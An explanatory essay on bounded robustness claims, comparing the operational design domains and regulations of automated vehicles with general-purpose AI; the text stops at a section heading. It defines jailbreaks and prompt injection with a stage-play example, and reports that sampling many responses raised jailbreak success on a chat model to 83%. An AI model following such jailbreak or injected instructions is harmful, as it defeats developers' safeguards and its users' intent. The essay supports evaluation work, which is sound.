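# Robustness claims bounded by an operational design domain, and whether general-purpose AI can carry one

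## What does a robustness claim have to state before it can be tested?

Robustness is a system's ability to keep working when its inputs or surroundings change. In machine learning, the word covers both a camera system that still detects pedestrians in fog and a spam filter that still works against professional spammers. A robustness claim is a statement that a system keeps a named property or level of performance when conditions vary, including when someone varies them on purpose.

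Makers of automated vehicles tie robustness claims to an operational design domain (ODD), a stated list of the conditions (road types, weather, speeds, times of day) in which the system is designed to function. The maker claims safe operation only under those conditions. When conditions stop matching the list, for example because it has started to snow, engineers call this a domain exit. A component that checks for domain exits during the drive is called a runtime monitor.

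General-purpose AI comes without such a list. The term means a model, or a system built on one, that can perform many different tasks and that its developer does not release for a single stated use. Chat assistants that write code and translate poems are a familiar example. People attack these systems too, mostly with words. A jailbreak is an input written to make a model produce output that its developer tried to prevent. For example, a user who wants instructions for a nerve agent might present the request as a stage play about two chemists. Prompt injection usually comes from a third party, who hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email. The model then follows them against the wishes of its user or operator.

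Whether anyone can make the carmaker's kind of claim about such a system depends on what that kind of claim contains.

### "Under any circumstances"

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC call an AI system robust if it can keep performing at the same level "under any circumstances". The definition appears in their technical report on neural networks, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), with a note that keeps it broad enough to include hardware failure.

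Taken literally, this is a claim about everything that could ever happen to the system, so a single counterexample refutes it, and unplugging the system is enough to produce one. No amount of testing could establish the claim, because a finite run of passes is equally consistent with a system that always works and one that will fail on the next input. The committee's proposal for a later part of the series, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) -- Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, uses the wording "under any conditions" but concedes that nobody can test every input, either because there are too many or because the domain of use is open and hard to confine.

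In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) found the same problem in research on attacks against image classifiers. They ask that every defence state a threat model, meaning assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without one, they write, proposed defences are often "either not falsifiable or trivially falsifiable". The plug example is the trivial case. A claim is unfalsifiable if the claimant can dismiss any failure by saying that nobody meant to include those circumstances.

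Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, object that testers cannot use abstract definitions like the ISO/IEC one, and they ask for two specifications: robustness of what, and robustness to what. They mainly criticize the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of robustness but sets no metric or threshold for it. They argue that robustness depends on the setting rather than being a fixed property of a system, since the same system may be robust in one setting and fragile in another.

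ISO/IEC's December 2025 draft, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), repeats the "any circumstances" definition but also requires the organisation to document the system's intended domain of use, state whether the assessment concerns conditions inside or outside that domain, and set and justify its pass thresholds. In the draft's running example, a speech recogniser for German as spoken in Germany, background chatter is a condition inside the domain and Austrian German is outside it. The procedure, which is still a draft and could change, therefore tests a claim relative to a domain, so the committee does not seem to apply its much broader definition as written.

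### The parts of the claim

Take an imaginary maker of that recogniser, who wants to say something that a test could count against.

The maker first has to specify the system, S, by stating its version, its settings and whether it has guardrails, which are checks placed around a model that block or alter its inputs, outputs or actions. For a language model, the settings include the operator's standing instructions and the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026, *Comparison requires valid measurement*).

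The claim must next state the property that has to hold, φ. In this example, φ could be that the transcript of a spoken command contains no wrong word. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the true criterion from the judge that decides in practice whether it was met, which is often another model. The judge's errors change the measured failure rate. If the judge catches only half of the real failures and raises no false alarms, a measured rate of 0.1% means a true rate of 0.2%.

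A robustness claim has to state the boundary of its conditions, D, such as adult speakers, German as spoken in Germany, and noise up to a stated level. It also has to state how often each condition occurs, because a failure rate is an average that depends on those frequencies. In an example from ISO/IEC's draft, the intended domain has equal numbers of men and women, but 80% of the actual users are men. A recogniser that failed on 0.2% of men's commands and none of women's would have a failure rate of 0.1% in the intended domain and 0.16% among the actual users, even though no new kind of input had appeared.

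The claim must also state the attacker bound, A, a limit on the attacker's access, knowledge, time, equipment or number of attempts. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) sorts such limits into knowledge, constraints and computational effort, with knowledge running from "white-box" (complete access to the model and its defences) down to "no-box" (none). Carlini and colleagues advise assuming, as cryptographers do, that the attacker knows how the defence works, and keeping secret only things that the defender can easily replace, like a key. The bound also determines what counts as a refutation. If the claim is that a defence withstands changes up to a certain size, an attack that uses a different kind of change doesn't refute it, though it may show that the claim is of little practical use. For the recogniser, the bound might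 allow a person in the same room to play up to ten sounds through a loudspeaker, no louder than normal speech.

The last two parts are a failure rate, ε, and the confidence with which the tests support it, 1 − δ. In symbols:

Pr over x ~ D [ some x′ in A(x) makes S violate φ ] ≤ ε, with confidence 1 − δ

Here x is a situation that occurs in D, weighted by how often it occurs there, and A(x) is the set of everything an attacker within the bound can turn x into. With no attacker, A(x) contains only x, and the formula reduces to an ordinary failure rate. The formula follows the form of one that Carlini and colleagues give for worst-case loss, which takes the maximum loss an attacker can cause on each natural input and averages those maximums.

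The maker claims that this version of the recogniser gets fewer than one command in a thousand wrong when used by adult speakers of Germany's German in rooms no noisier than the stated limit, even when somebody in the room may play ten sounds of their choosing at it. The maker also claims to have tests that support this figure at 95% confidence. A claim like this is bounded, meaning that it states the conditions, attackers or outcomes it covers, so a test can count for or against it.

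### What 3,000 clean trials support

Leave the attacker out for a moment. A tester draws n commands from D, independently of one another, and the recogniser gets every one right. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester asks which p would make the clean run a 5% fluke:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If n = 3,000, then p ≈ 0.001. This means 3,000 trials without a failure support, with 95% confidence, the claim that the failure rate is below 0.1%.

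Statisticians call this the rule of three, and medical researchers use it for side effects that did not appear in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30, but warns that detecting no events does not show that a treatment is free of the effect. The exact counts are slightly lower than the rule gives. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, lists 29, 299 and 2,995 clean trials for bounds of 10%, 1% and 0.1%. Lowering the bound by another factor of ten takes about ten times as many trials, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives 299,572 for a bound of one in 100,000.

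The 95% describes the test procedure, not the probability that this particular recogniser is fine. If the true failure rate were 0.1% or worse, a clean run this long would occur at most about one time in twenty. A single failure does not refute the claim, as it would refute a claim about any circumstances. One failure in 3,000 trials raises the bound to about 0.16%, and a tester who wanted to allow for one failure and still reach 0.1% should have planned for roughly 4,750 trials.

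The 0.1% bound assumes that the 3,000 trials are independent. Suppose the commands come from 120 speakers, 25 commands each. If the recogniser mishears one command because of a speaker's accent, it will probably mishear others from the same speaker, so those 25 commands provide less information than one command from each of 25 speakers. Kaur's correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per cluster (here, per speaker) and ρ is the correlation within a cluster. Even a modest ρ of 0.1 makes the divisor 3.4, so the 3,000 trials are worth about 880 independent ones, and the bound loosens from 0.1% to about 0.34%. Kaur calls this a first-order heuristic, so the exact figure is not very reliable, but the bound certainly loosens. In test suites for language models, the clusters are families of prompts generated from the same template.

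### Outside D, and against someone who chooses

The 3,000 trials provide no information about how the recogniser would perform for an Austrian speaker, because the test record would look the same whether it transcribed her perfectly or got every sentence wrong. Kaur argues more generally that if all of a system's failures lie in a region that the test almost never samples but the deployed system encounters nearly all the time, the test will find no failures and the deployed system will fail nearly always. Applying the test's bound to deployment requires a further assumption that links the two distributions, and somebody has to state and defend it.

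That assumption can't be taken for granted with language models. Kaur compared two widely used collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from real users, and found the test prompts a little over three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The comparison covers only ordinary use. The collections may be much more similar to what attackers type, but Kaur knows of no public corpus of real attacks large enough to check.

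An attacker can open a different gap without leaving D. An in-domain attack is one carried out while every condition in the operational design domain still holds, and ISO/IEC's draft likewise files resistance to deliberately misleading inputs under in-domain robustness. A failure rate of 0.1% measures how often bad inputs come up by themselves, not how hard they are to find, and the person with the loudspeaker does not draw sounds at random. Carlini and colleagues illustrate the difference with a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, so random testing can barely tell that system from one that never fails. An attacker who can work out which way to push the input does not have to rely on chance. On image tasks where classifiers had beaten humans, attackers could often push accuracy down to the level of random guessing.

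This is the difference between an average-case claim and a worst-case claim. A tester can estimate the average case by taking the mean over a few hundred or a few thousand sampled inputs. The worst case is the maximum over everything in A(x), which is usually intractable to compute, so testers approximate it by attacking the system as hard as they can. If they fail to break it, the evidence for robustness is only as strong as their attacks. Drawing another million random commands would make the average more precise but still wouldn't establish the maximum.

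Even an unskilled attacker is more likely to succeed with more attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. At a failure rate of exactly 0.1%, 3,000 attempts give the attacker a 95% chance of success, by the same calculation that underlies the rule of three. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that at a failure rate of 1%, 392 attempts give a 98% chance.

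They also sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, a small chat model from Meta, with no jailbreak technique, and sampled 50 responses to each at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. An earlier study had reported 31% for the same model and requests with a single response each. The comparison is loose, because the two studies used different judges and many of the "harmful" requests were innocuous, and the model is years out of date. Still, if each attempt has some chance of success, more attempts make at least one success more likely. A claim that leaves the number of attempts out of the attacker bound therefore omits a factor that can change success from rare to nearly certain.

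For a recogniser or a car, D follows from the intended purpose, the use for which the provider says the system is meant. A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose. Its developer can still name the version, the forbidden output and the attacker, but without D the probability in the formula has no defined population. If 3,000 prompts produce no forbidden output, the bound "below 0.1%" holds only for whatever collection the tester drew them from. If the developer defines D as everything a user might type, without frequencies, there is no rate to bound. The claim can then only be that the model never produces the forbidden output, and the first jailbreak refutes it. Can a robustness claim about such a system do without D, or can something else take its place?

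## How is an operational design domain written and enforced for a vehicle?

The maker of an automated vehicle is supposed to write down its operational design domain, D, before claiming anything about safety. SAE International, an engineers' association, publishes the standard J3016, which sorts driving automation into levels. It defines an operational design domain as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, "is specifically designed to function". *ODD-diLLMma*, a study of commercial driving systems by Hildebrandt, Woodlief and Elbaum, quotes the definition along with its examples, which include restrictions of place, time of day and environment, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road. A domain can therefore contain requirements as well as exclusions. For example, a lane-keeping feature may need visible lane markings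 and a road free of snow.

The levels run from 0 (no automation) to 5. At Level 1 the car either steers or controls its speed. At Level 2 it does both, while the driver watches the road and remains responsible. A Level 3 system does all of the driving while it is switched on, so the driver may look away but has to take over when asked. At Level 4 nobody has to take over, because the system can bring the car to a safe stop. UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance, draws the main line between Levels 2 and 3. Assistance supports a driver without replacing them, and only a system at Level 3 or above can manage every situation reasonably expected in its domain.

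Features at Levels 1 to 4 all have a limited domain, but the level determines who must notice when the car leaves it. At Level 2 the domain is advice to the driver, who must watch for the exit, while at Levels 3 and 4 the system must detect it and respond.

ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), the international standard for specifying these domains (ISO 34503), is aimed mainly at Levels 3 and 4 and treats Level 5 as unlimited. This is still a weaker claim than performance "under any circumstances", because J3016 defines a Level 5 car as one that can drive wherever a typically skilled person could reasonably drive an ordinary car, so it may have to wait in a whiteout or on a flooded road. The comparison with a human driver provides a boundary of sorts, though a tester would find it much harder to apply than a speed limit.

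### A domain for motorway lane keeping

ISO 34503 and the earlier British specification PAS 1883 group the conditions under the same three top-level classes. Scenery covers things that don't move, such as road types, lanes, junctions, tunnels and roadworks. Environmental conditions are weather, light, airborne particles such as smoke, and connectivity, which includes satellite positioning. Dynamic elements are other road users and the vehicle itself.

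An imaginary maker of a Level 3 motorway feature might fill in the classes like this:

| Class | Attribute | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Road | German motorways with a barrier between directions, closed to pedestrians and cyclists |
| Scenery | Lane markings | Visible on both sides of the lane for at least 50 m ahead |
| Scenery | Exclusions | Roadworks and toll stations |
| Environment | Rain | Up to 2.5 mm per hour at speeds up to 80 km/h; none at higher speeds |
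| Environment | Visibility | At least 200 m |
| Environment | Road surface | Above 3 °C, with no snow or ice |
| Environment | Light | Daylight of at least 1,000 lux, roughly an overcast day |
| Dynamic elements | Own speed | 0 to 130 km/h, without a trailer |
| Dynamic elements | Other traffic | Cars, lorries, buses and motorcycles |

The numbers are invented, but regulators have considered asking for numbers like these. The European Commission's working draft of the EU's rules (2021) listed minimum visibility in fog, maximum rainfall, snowfall and wind speed, and limits on brightness and temperature.

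The rain limit depends on speed, so the two have to be checked together. A car doing 100 km/h in light rain is outside the domain, even though the feature allows each condition on its own. The car must also be able to detect when it crosses each limit. A typical windscreen sensor measures how drops on the glass scatter light, not rainfall in millimetres per hour, so this maker would need separate tests to show that the sensor's threshold matches the written limit. No row covers a person who repaints the lane markings to mislead the car, because every listed condition could still hold.

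A computer can also process a domain description written this precisely. Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade magazine, reported in 2022 on ASAM OpenODD, a format meant to let companies and authorities exchange and compare domain descriptions.

### A domain exit in the rain

The legal model for such a feature is *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), on automated lane keeping systems. Once a driver switches one on, it steers, accelerates and brakes for long periods without further input. The regulation took effect in January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties.

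The system may switch on only if the driver is in the seat, belted and available to take over; the data recorder works; a self-check has found no relevant failure; the car is on the right kind of road; and "the environmental and infrastructural conditions allow the operation". If any of these conditions stops holding, the system must immediately ask the driver to take over, unless another clause provides otherwise. The regulation calls this request a transition demand.

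Suppose the car is driving at 120 km/h on a dry motorway when light rain begins. It slows to 80 km/h and stays within its domain. Then the rain increases to 4 mm per hour. Under the regulation, bad weather is an unplanned event, so the runtime monitor must trigger a transition demand as soon as it detects the change. For a planned event, such as reaching the driver's motorway exit, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver doesn't respond. According to the transport ministry's directorate DGITM (2022), French law similarly requires the system to request a takeover when its conditions of use no longer hold, or when it predicts that they will probably stop holding.

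The driver gets a visual signal together with a sound or a vibration, and the car shuts off any film on its built-in screen. The car keeps driving and may slow down, but it must not stop unless the situation requires it. Within four seconds, the warning must become more insistent and include a vibration. If the driver takes the wheel and the system confirms that they are paying attention, for instance because they are looking at the road, the system switches off and the driver is in control.

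If the driver does nothing, the car starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally no earlier than ten seconds after the demand began. It turns on its hazard lights, brakes at a rate that should not exceed 4 m/s², and stops in the safest place it can reach, which might be the hard shoulder or its own lane. SAE calls this stable, stopped state a minimal risk condition. The system then switches off, and the driver cannot reactivate it until they restart the engine.

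At 80 km/h the car covers about 220 m in those ten seconds and another 60 m while braking, so it drives itself for nearly 16 seconds in rain that its maker excluded. From 130 km/h the same sequence would take about 19 seconds and 520 m. The United Nations regulation allows for this with a second boundary, the "boundary of functional operation", which marks the physical limits within which the system can still drive, including during a transition demand and a minimum risk manoeuvre. The maker therefore needs evidence about conditions just outside the domain as well as inside it. If rain worsens gradually, the car will probably stay within the second boundary long enough to hand over or stop, but it might not if a cloudburst blinds the sensors within two seconds.

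The car must record each transition demand with a code for the reason, such as an unplanned event, a planned event, an absent driver or a system failure. But the required codes do not distinguish rain from missing lane markings, so an investigator would need other data to find out which limit the car had crossed.

### What the law fixes and what the maker declares

Regulation 157 defines the domain as a set of conditions "within the boundaries fixed by this regulation". Lawmakers set the outer limits, and the manufacturer declares a smaller domain within them.

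The original outer boundary was 60 km/h, which on a motorway mostly means congested traffic. An amendment that took effect on 4 January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h but attached conditions to the higher speeds. Above 60 km/h, the car must be able to change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre, so that it doesn't have to stop in a fast lane. It also has to see far enough ahead. The required forward detection range is 46 m for a top speed of 60 km/h, 90 m for 100 km/h and 150 m for 130 km/h, on the assumption that the car brakes at 5 m/s². The last figure is easy to check:

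braking distance = v² / 2a = (36.1 m/s)² / (2 × 5 m/s²) ≈ 130 m

The other 20 m give the system about half a second to react.

The required range is enough only on a road where the car can brake that hard. On a slippery road, or when spray shortens the sensors' range, the system must lower its maximum speed until it can again stop behind a stationary vehicle. If the range falls to 75 m and the wet surface allows only 3 m/s², the safe speed is about 70 km/h with the same half-second reaction time. The maker's declared speed limit therefore applies only in good conditions, and the car has to recalculate the actual limit as it drives.

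The United Nations text is also unusually exact about the property that must hold inside these limits (φ, in the notation for the speech recogniser). Take a slower car that cuts in ahead. The automated car must avoid a collision if the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds and the time to collision, measured as its wheel comes 0.3 m over the line, exceeds

v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

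where v is the difference in speed. If the difference is 36 km/h, or 10 m/s, the threshold is 1.18 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of about 12 m. A crash that begins with a 15 m gap would be evidence against the maker's claim, provided the other conditions held, and a crash that begins with a 5 m gap would not violate this particular requirement. Where the regulation gives no such formula, the system must perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver.

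The weather condition, that "conditions allow the operation", has no comparable number for how much rain is too much. The maker has to state the limits of the domain, list the types of situation that trigger a transition demand and explain how the system copes when its detection range shrinks. The approval authority has to judge whether the maker's own limit is good enough.

Newer rules cover a much wider range of vehicles. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted an international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The regulation, known as Regulation 185, is not yet in force. A notice dated 30 July gives participating countries six months to block it before it counts as adopted under the treaty (United Nations, 2026).

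A parallel text, called a global technical regulation, went through the same process. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the draft requires a maker to describe the geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users for which it designed the system. The maker must also present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use, and must report safety-relevant occurrences once the vehicles are on the road. *ADS* (2026), a page on the rule-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, adds that the maker must validate the system in simulation, on a test track and in real traffic. Regulation 157 limits all makers to one kind of road, while the new texts appear to let each maker choose its domain and to require an argument that the system is safe there.

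The first versions of the regulations do not prescribe a vocabulary for describing the operational design domain (ODD), and a work list on GlobalAutoRegs includes a taxonomy among the items left out. ISO 34503 supplies one, but unless regulators require makers to use it or something similar, different makers may mean different things by "rain". Separate draft guidance deals with operation outside the domain, and *GlobalAutoRegs' ADS guidance and interpretation document* records a change of wording there, from "violation" to "failure to meet the ODD conditions". The new phrase is more accurate because a vehicle can end up outside its domain without anyone breaking a rule, for example when it starts to snow.

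National and regional rules are at different stages. The EU has had type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. The text, available on EUR-Lex, sets parameters for traffic scenarios and criteria for judging whether the maker's safety concept handles them. A 2026 amendment, also on EUR-Lex, defines automated valet parking as a feature that parks the vehicle within an operational design domain. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed a voluntary scheme for evaluating automated vehicles in *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025). A year later, NHTSA asked for public comments on the draft UN text, partly to decide how it might relate to future American rules. According to the session notes on GlobalAutoRegs, China's delegate described a national regulation that builds on the UN draft and adds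 more detailed provisions.

### Sampling tests from the domain

Once the maker has a list of conditions, testers can generate tests from it. They start with a type of event, such as another car cutting in, and vary its parameters within the domain, with each combination of values giving one concrete test. The guidance in Regulation 157 suggests many of these parameters: the number and width of lanes, the slope and condition of the road, the lane markings, light, weather, and the starting speeds and distances of the vehicles.

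There are far too many combinations of conditions to test them all. Dividing just eight parameters into four bands each gives 4⁸ = 65,536 combinations for a single type of event. A common compromise is to test every pair of bands from different parameters at least once, such as heavy traffic with low sun, or low sun with a worn lane marking. There are only 448 such pairs, and each test includes 28 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen tests are enough. The tester can then report 100% coverage of pairs after trying less than 0.1% of the combinations. A coverage percentage is therefore hard to interpret unless the maker also states what it counted and how it chose the bands.

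The United Nations regulation allows assessors to judge a maker's results by coverage and set minimum thresholds, and it requires them to examine how the maker chose its scenarios. The authority checks only selected hazards, and its own tests must include some critical scenarios, such as those with the system at the edge of its domain. Simulation can fill gaps but cannot replace the required physical tests. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* interprets the new Regulation 185 as stricter, in that makers would have to prove coverage of the domain to get a certificate and could not use miles driven as evidence. Foretellix sells tools for measuring coverage, so it has an interest in that interpretation.

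A feature's overall failure rate depends partly on how often each condition occurs, as with the speech recogniser, and coverage doesn't measure that. If the imaginary feature fails ten times as often in light rain as on a dry road, its overall failure rate nearly doubles when the share of driving in rain rises from 5% to 20%. Regulation 157 requires the maker to show that the system does not increase risk compared with manual driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. For the overall comparison, the maker has to collect separate data on how people use the car.

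### "Rain", "heavy rain" and a hiking trail

Hildebrandt and colleagues read the public descriptions of the operational design domains for ten features from GMC, Tesla and comma.ai, which makes a driver-assistance system called openpilot. Most descriptions listed what the feature could not handle rather than what it could. GMC excluded "rain" and comma.ai "heavy rain", but neither gave enough detail to tell whether they meant different amounts of water. Tesla used both terms for different features of the same car. Several descriptions excluded "sharp" curves without giving a radius, though engineers can measure curvature. Makers may have more exact versions internally, but drivers and outside testers can read only the public ones.

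The researchers then checked whether images of real driving fell inside openpilot's published domain. They ran three versions of the software on images from two collections of comma.ai's driving video and one of unrelated dashcam footage. They counted an image as a failure when two versions disagreed about the steering angle by more than 45 degrees, and as a pass when all three agreed to within one degree. They drew 250 passes and 250 failures from each collection and judged all 1,500 images by hand against eleven conditions in the published description. Because their individual judgements had differed, they first had to agree on rules for applying the conditions.

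In comma.ai's own collections, 46.4% and 42.4% of the sampled images were outside the domain, most often because they showed an intersection. Those percentages probably overstate the share in the full collections, because half of each sample consisted of failures, which made up only about 2% of all the images and were much more likely to be outside the domain. Among the passes, 23.6% and 11.2% were outside it.

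Failures inside the domain are more worrying for anyone relying on a bounded claim. In the two comma.ai collections, 30.8% and 26.4% of the failing images met every published condition. A large disagreement between software versions is only a rough sign of an error, since an older version may have failed where the newest one was right. Even so, at least one version was far off in conditions where a reader of the description would have had no reason to expect trouble.

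Other images, including one of a drive-through restaurant and one of a hiking trail, showed that the description was incomplete. These two broke none of the eleven conditions, so they counted as inside the domain, although comma.ai surely never meant its lane-keeping feature to be used on a hiking trail. A list of exclusions covers only the problems its writers thought of. A list of permitted road types, like the one in Regulation 157, would have excluded the trail even if nobody had thought of trails.

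The researchers also tried to automate the check. They turned each condition into a yes-or-no question, such as whether the image shows an intersection, and gave it to a language model along with the image. An image counted as inside the domain only if the answers to all eleven questions were favourable. They tested GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, and Vicuna, a small open model. Both are now several generations old.

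When GPT-4V classified an image as inside the domain, it was right 73.9% of the time. On the older comma.ai collection, a person who reviewed only the 10% of failing images that GPT-4V flagged would have found 24.7% of the in-domain failures, about two and a half times as many as in a random tenth, but would have missed the rest. With a better prompt, Vicuna found 80.3% of the in-domain failures in the newer collection, but a person would have had to review 62.4% of the images.

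Averaged over models and conditions, the answers were about 90% accurate. But if the errors were independent, a checker with 90% accuracy on each of eleven conditions would get all eleven right for only about a third of the images. Hildebrandt and colleagues built their checker to sort recorded images for developers, and it saves them work. Monitoring a moving car is harder. The monitor has to answer within moments, and if it wrongly reports that the car is inside its domain, the driver gets no warning. Newer models would probably do better on the images, but no model can determine whether rain exceeds the limit for "heavy rain" if the maker never set one.

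### Driver assistance outside its conditions

A Level 2 car might not check whether it is within its operational design domain. On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was driving on Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, on a highway near Williston, Florida, when a lorry turned across its path. The car hit the side of the trailer, and the Tesla's driver died. Tesla's manual recommended the steering feature for limited-access roads, where vehicles join and leave by ramps and no traffic crosses. This highway had crossing traffic, but the driver could still switch the feature on.

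The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States but cannot make rules, published its findings in 2017. It blamed the lorry driver for failing to yield and the car driver for inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. It also found that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting the driver disengage for long periods and use the system in ways that contradicted Tesla's guidance. The board recommended that makers of Level 2 systems build in safeguards that limit the systems' use to the conditions they were designed for. It asked NHTSA to develop a way to verify that makers had done so.

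On 1 March 2019, in Delray Beach, Florida, a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot drove under a lorry crossing the highway, killing the Tesla's driver. He had switched Autopilot on about ten seconds before the crash, on a road with crossing traffic. In its 2020 report, the NTSB listed as contributing causes Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to suitable conditions and NHTSA's failure to develop a method for verifying such limits. Tesla had told the investigators that domain limits do not apply to a Level 2 system, because the driver decides where its use is acceptable.

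Tesla's answer is consistent with how the levels divide responsibility, and a driver who follows the manual will stay inside the domain. But a safety claim that holds only inside the domain then depends on drivers following the manual, and in both crashes the driver had not. Road type is also one of the easier conditions to check automatically, since a car with a map and satellite positioning can usually determine whether it is on a limited-access road. A Level 3 system approved under Regulation 157 would have had to block activation at both places.

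NHTSA opened its own investigation in 2021, after a series of crashes of Teslas on Autopilot into parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States and sent them a software update. The update added more prominent warnings and extra checks on the driver's attention, including when the driver used the steering feature away from limited-access roads, and it suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings. It did not confine the feature to limited-access roads. When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it said it had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a role. At the same time, it opened a new inquiry into whether the update was adequate, partly because cars had crashed after receiving it.

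## Does the operational design domain limit what an attacker can do to a vehicle?

A driverless taxi might be permitted to drive only on town streets, in dry weather and daylight, at up to 50 km/h. One night somebody puts a few black and white stickers on a stop sign. The next morning is clear, the taxi approaches at 40 km/h, and its camera software reads the sign as a speed limit. The street, weather, light and speed are all within the permitted limits, so the runtime monitor raises no alert and the taxi enters the junction without stopping.

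This is an in-domain attack. In the notation used for the speech recogniser, the taxi was in a situation x that belongs to D, but D does not limit A(x), the set of things an attacker can turn x into.

An operational design domain rules out some attacks as a side effect. A false sign projected with a lamp will probably fail against a car that drives only in bright daylight, and an attacker on foot has fewer opportunities on a motorway closed to pedestrians. If someone paints over the lane markings that a Level 3 car needs, a listed condition no longer holds, and the car should notice. But an attacker can still use any method that works inside the domain. A maker who wants to claim that the taxi obeys stop signs even under attack therefore has to state two bounds, one on the driving conditions and one on what the attacker can do.

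### Which standard covers the attacker?

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is the main safety standard for vehicles that misjudge their surroundings. It deals with hazards from "functional insufficiencies", where nothing has broken but the specification or performance was not good enough. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults.

ISO 21448 covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse" but excludes "cybersecurity threats" and "deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use", which it calls feature abuse. A draft scope text in the standards catalogue GlobalSpec gives the example of a substitute hand that fools the sensor checking for hands on the wheel.

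That example concerns a user of the car. The person with the stickers isn't using the taxi, so the exclusion that applies is probably the one for cybersecurity, even though nobody has broken into a computer. ISO 21448 therefore applies when ordinary graffiti happens to confuse the taxi, because the misreading is a functional insufficiency, but not when someone designed the same marks to confuse it, because they are then a threat. ISO is revising the text, and the scope of the working draft listed in July 2026 keeps both exclusions.

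Threats belong to ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles. An analyst lists the ways in which someone could attack the vehicle, rates each for impact and feasibility, combines the two into a risk level and decides what to do about it. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* describes four levels of feasibility, running from high, for an attack that takes little effort, to very low, for one that takes a great deal (*Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023)). The analyst can estimate the effort from five factors. For the stickers, the assessment might look like this:

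| Factor | What the analyst asks | Stickers on a stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | How long does it take to find the weakness and carry out the attack? | Perhaps days with a published method, much longer without one |
| Specialist expertise | What skills does the attacker need? | Some machine learning to design the pattern, none to apply it |
| Knowledge of the item | How much must the attacker know about this vehicle? | Little, if a pattern designed on public models also fools the taxi |
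| Window of opportunity | How much access does the attacker need, and for how long? | A few minutes at the sign and no access to the taxi |
| Equipment | What tools does the attack take? | A computer and a printer |

The analyst adds up the numerical values of the answers to get the rating, according to the software company No Magic's manual for its analysis tool. *Attack Feasibility*, a glossary entry from another toolmaker, itemis, says the result measures what an attack requires of the attacker, not how probable it is, because attackers "choose the path with the least effort". A hazard analysis under ISO 26262, by contrast, considers how often the vehicle is exposed to a dangerous situation. That makes sense for rain, but nobody can estimate from past weather or traffic how often signs will be doctored.

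Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, did both kinds of analysis for camera-based perception at Levels 3 and 4. One threat they rated is a sticker on a vehicle that makes the software classify the road as empty. They rated its impact high, its feasibility medium because the attacker has to get physically close, and the resulting risk high. They acknowledge that the ratings rest on their own judgement, not on incident data, so another team could reasonably reach different ones.

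A maker could turn the effort score into an attacker bound. If c(a) is the score of attack a and C is a chosen limit, then A(x) contains every situation that attacks with c(a) ≤ C can produce from situation x. The taxi's maker might claim that, within its domain, the taxi stops at 999 out of 1,000 stop signs under any attack that scores no more than C. A feasibility rating alone supports a much weaker claim, since it applies only to the attacks that the analysts thought of. It also goes out of date, because once somebody publishes a working method, the next attacker needs less time and expertise.

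### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for learned components

The taxi's sign recogniser is a neural network, and ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to such components. It adds a model of how their errors arise, a safety life cycle, guidance on managing data, and a method for deriving safety requirements. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), those requirements are derived partly from a definition of the input space. For the taxi, this could mean translating "dry weather and daylight" into ranges of brightness and contrast in the camera image.

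Some of the ISO document's measures should also make attacks harder. Pavlitska and colleagues mention redundancy, robustness testing and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the data). But ISO limits the document to insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors. The introduction's table of related publications includes no cybersecurity standard, and the introduction leaves hazard and risk analysis to be done at the level of the whole vehicle. The document therefore helps a maker specify D and test the recogniser within it, but the maker still needs ISO/SAE 21434 or something similar to address attacks.

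### Stickers on a stop sign, 2017
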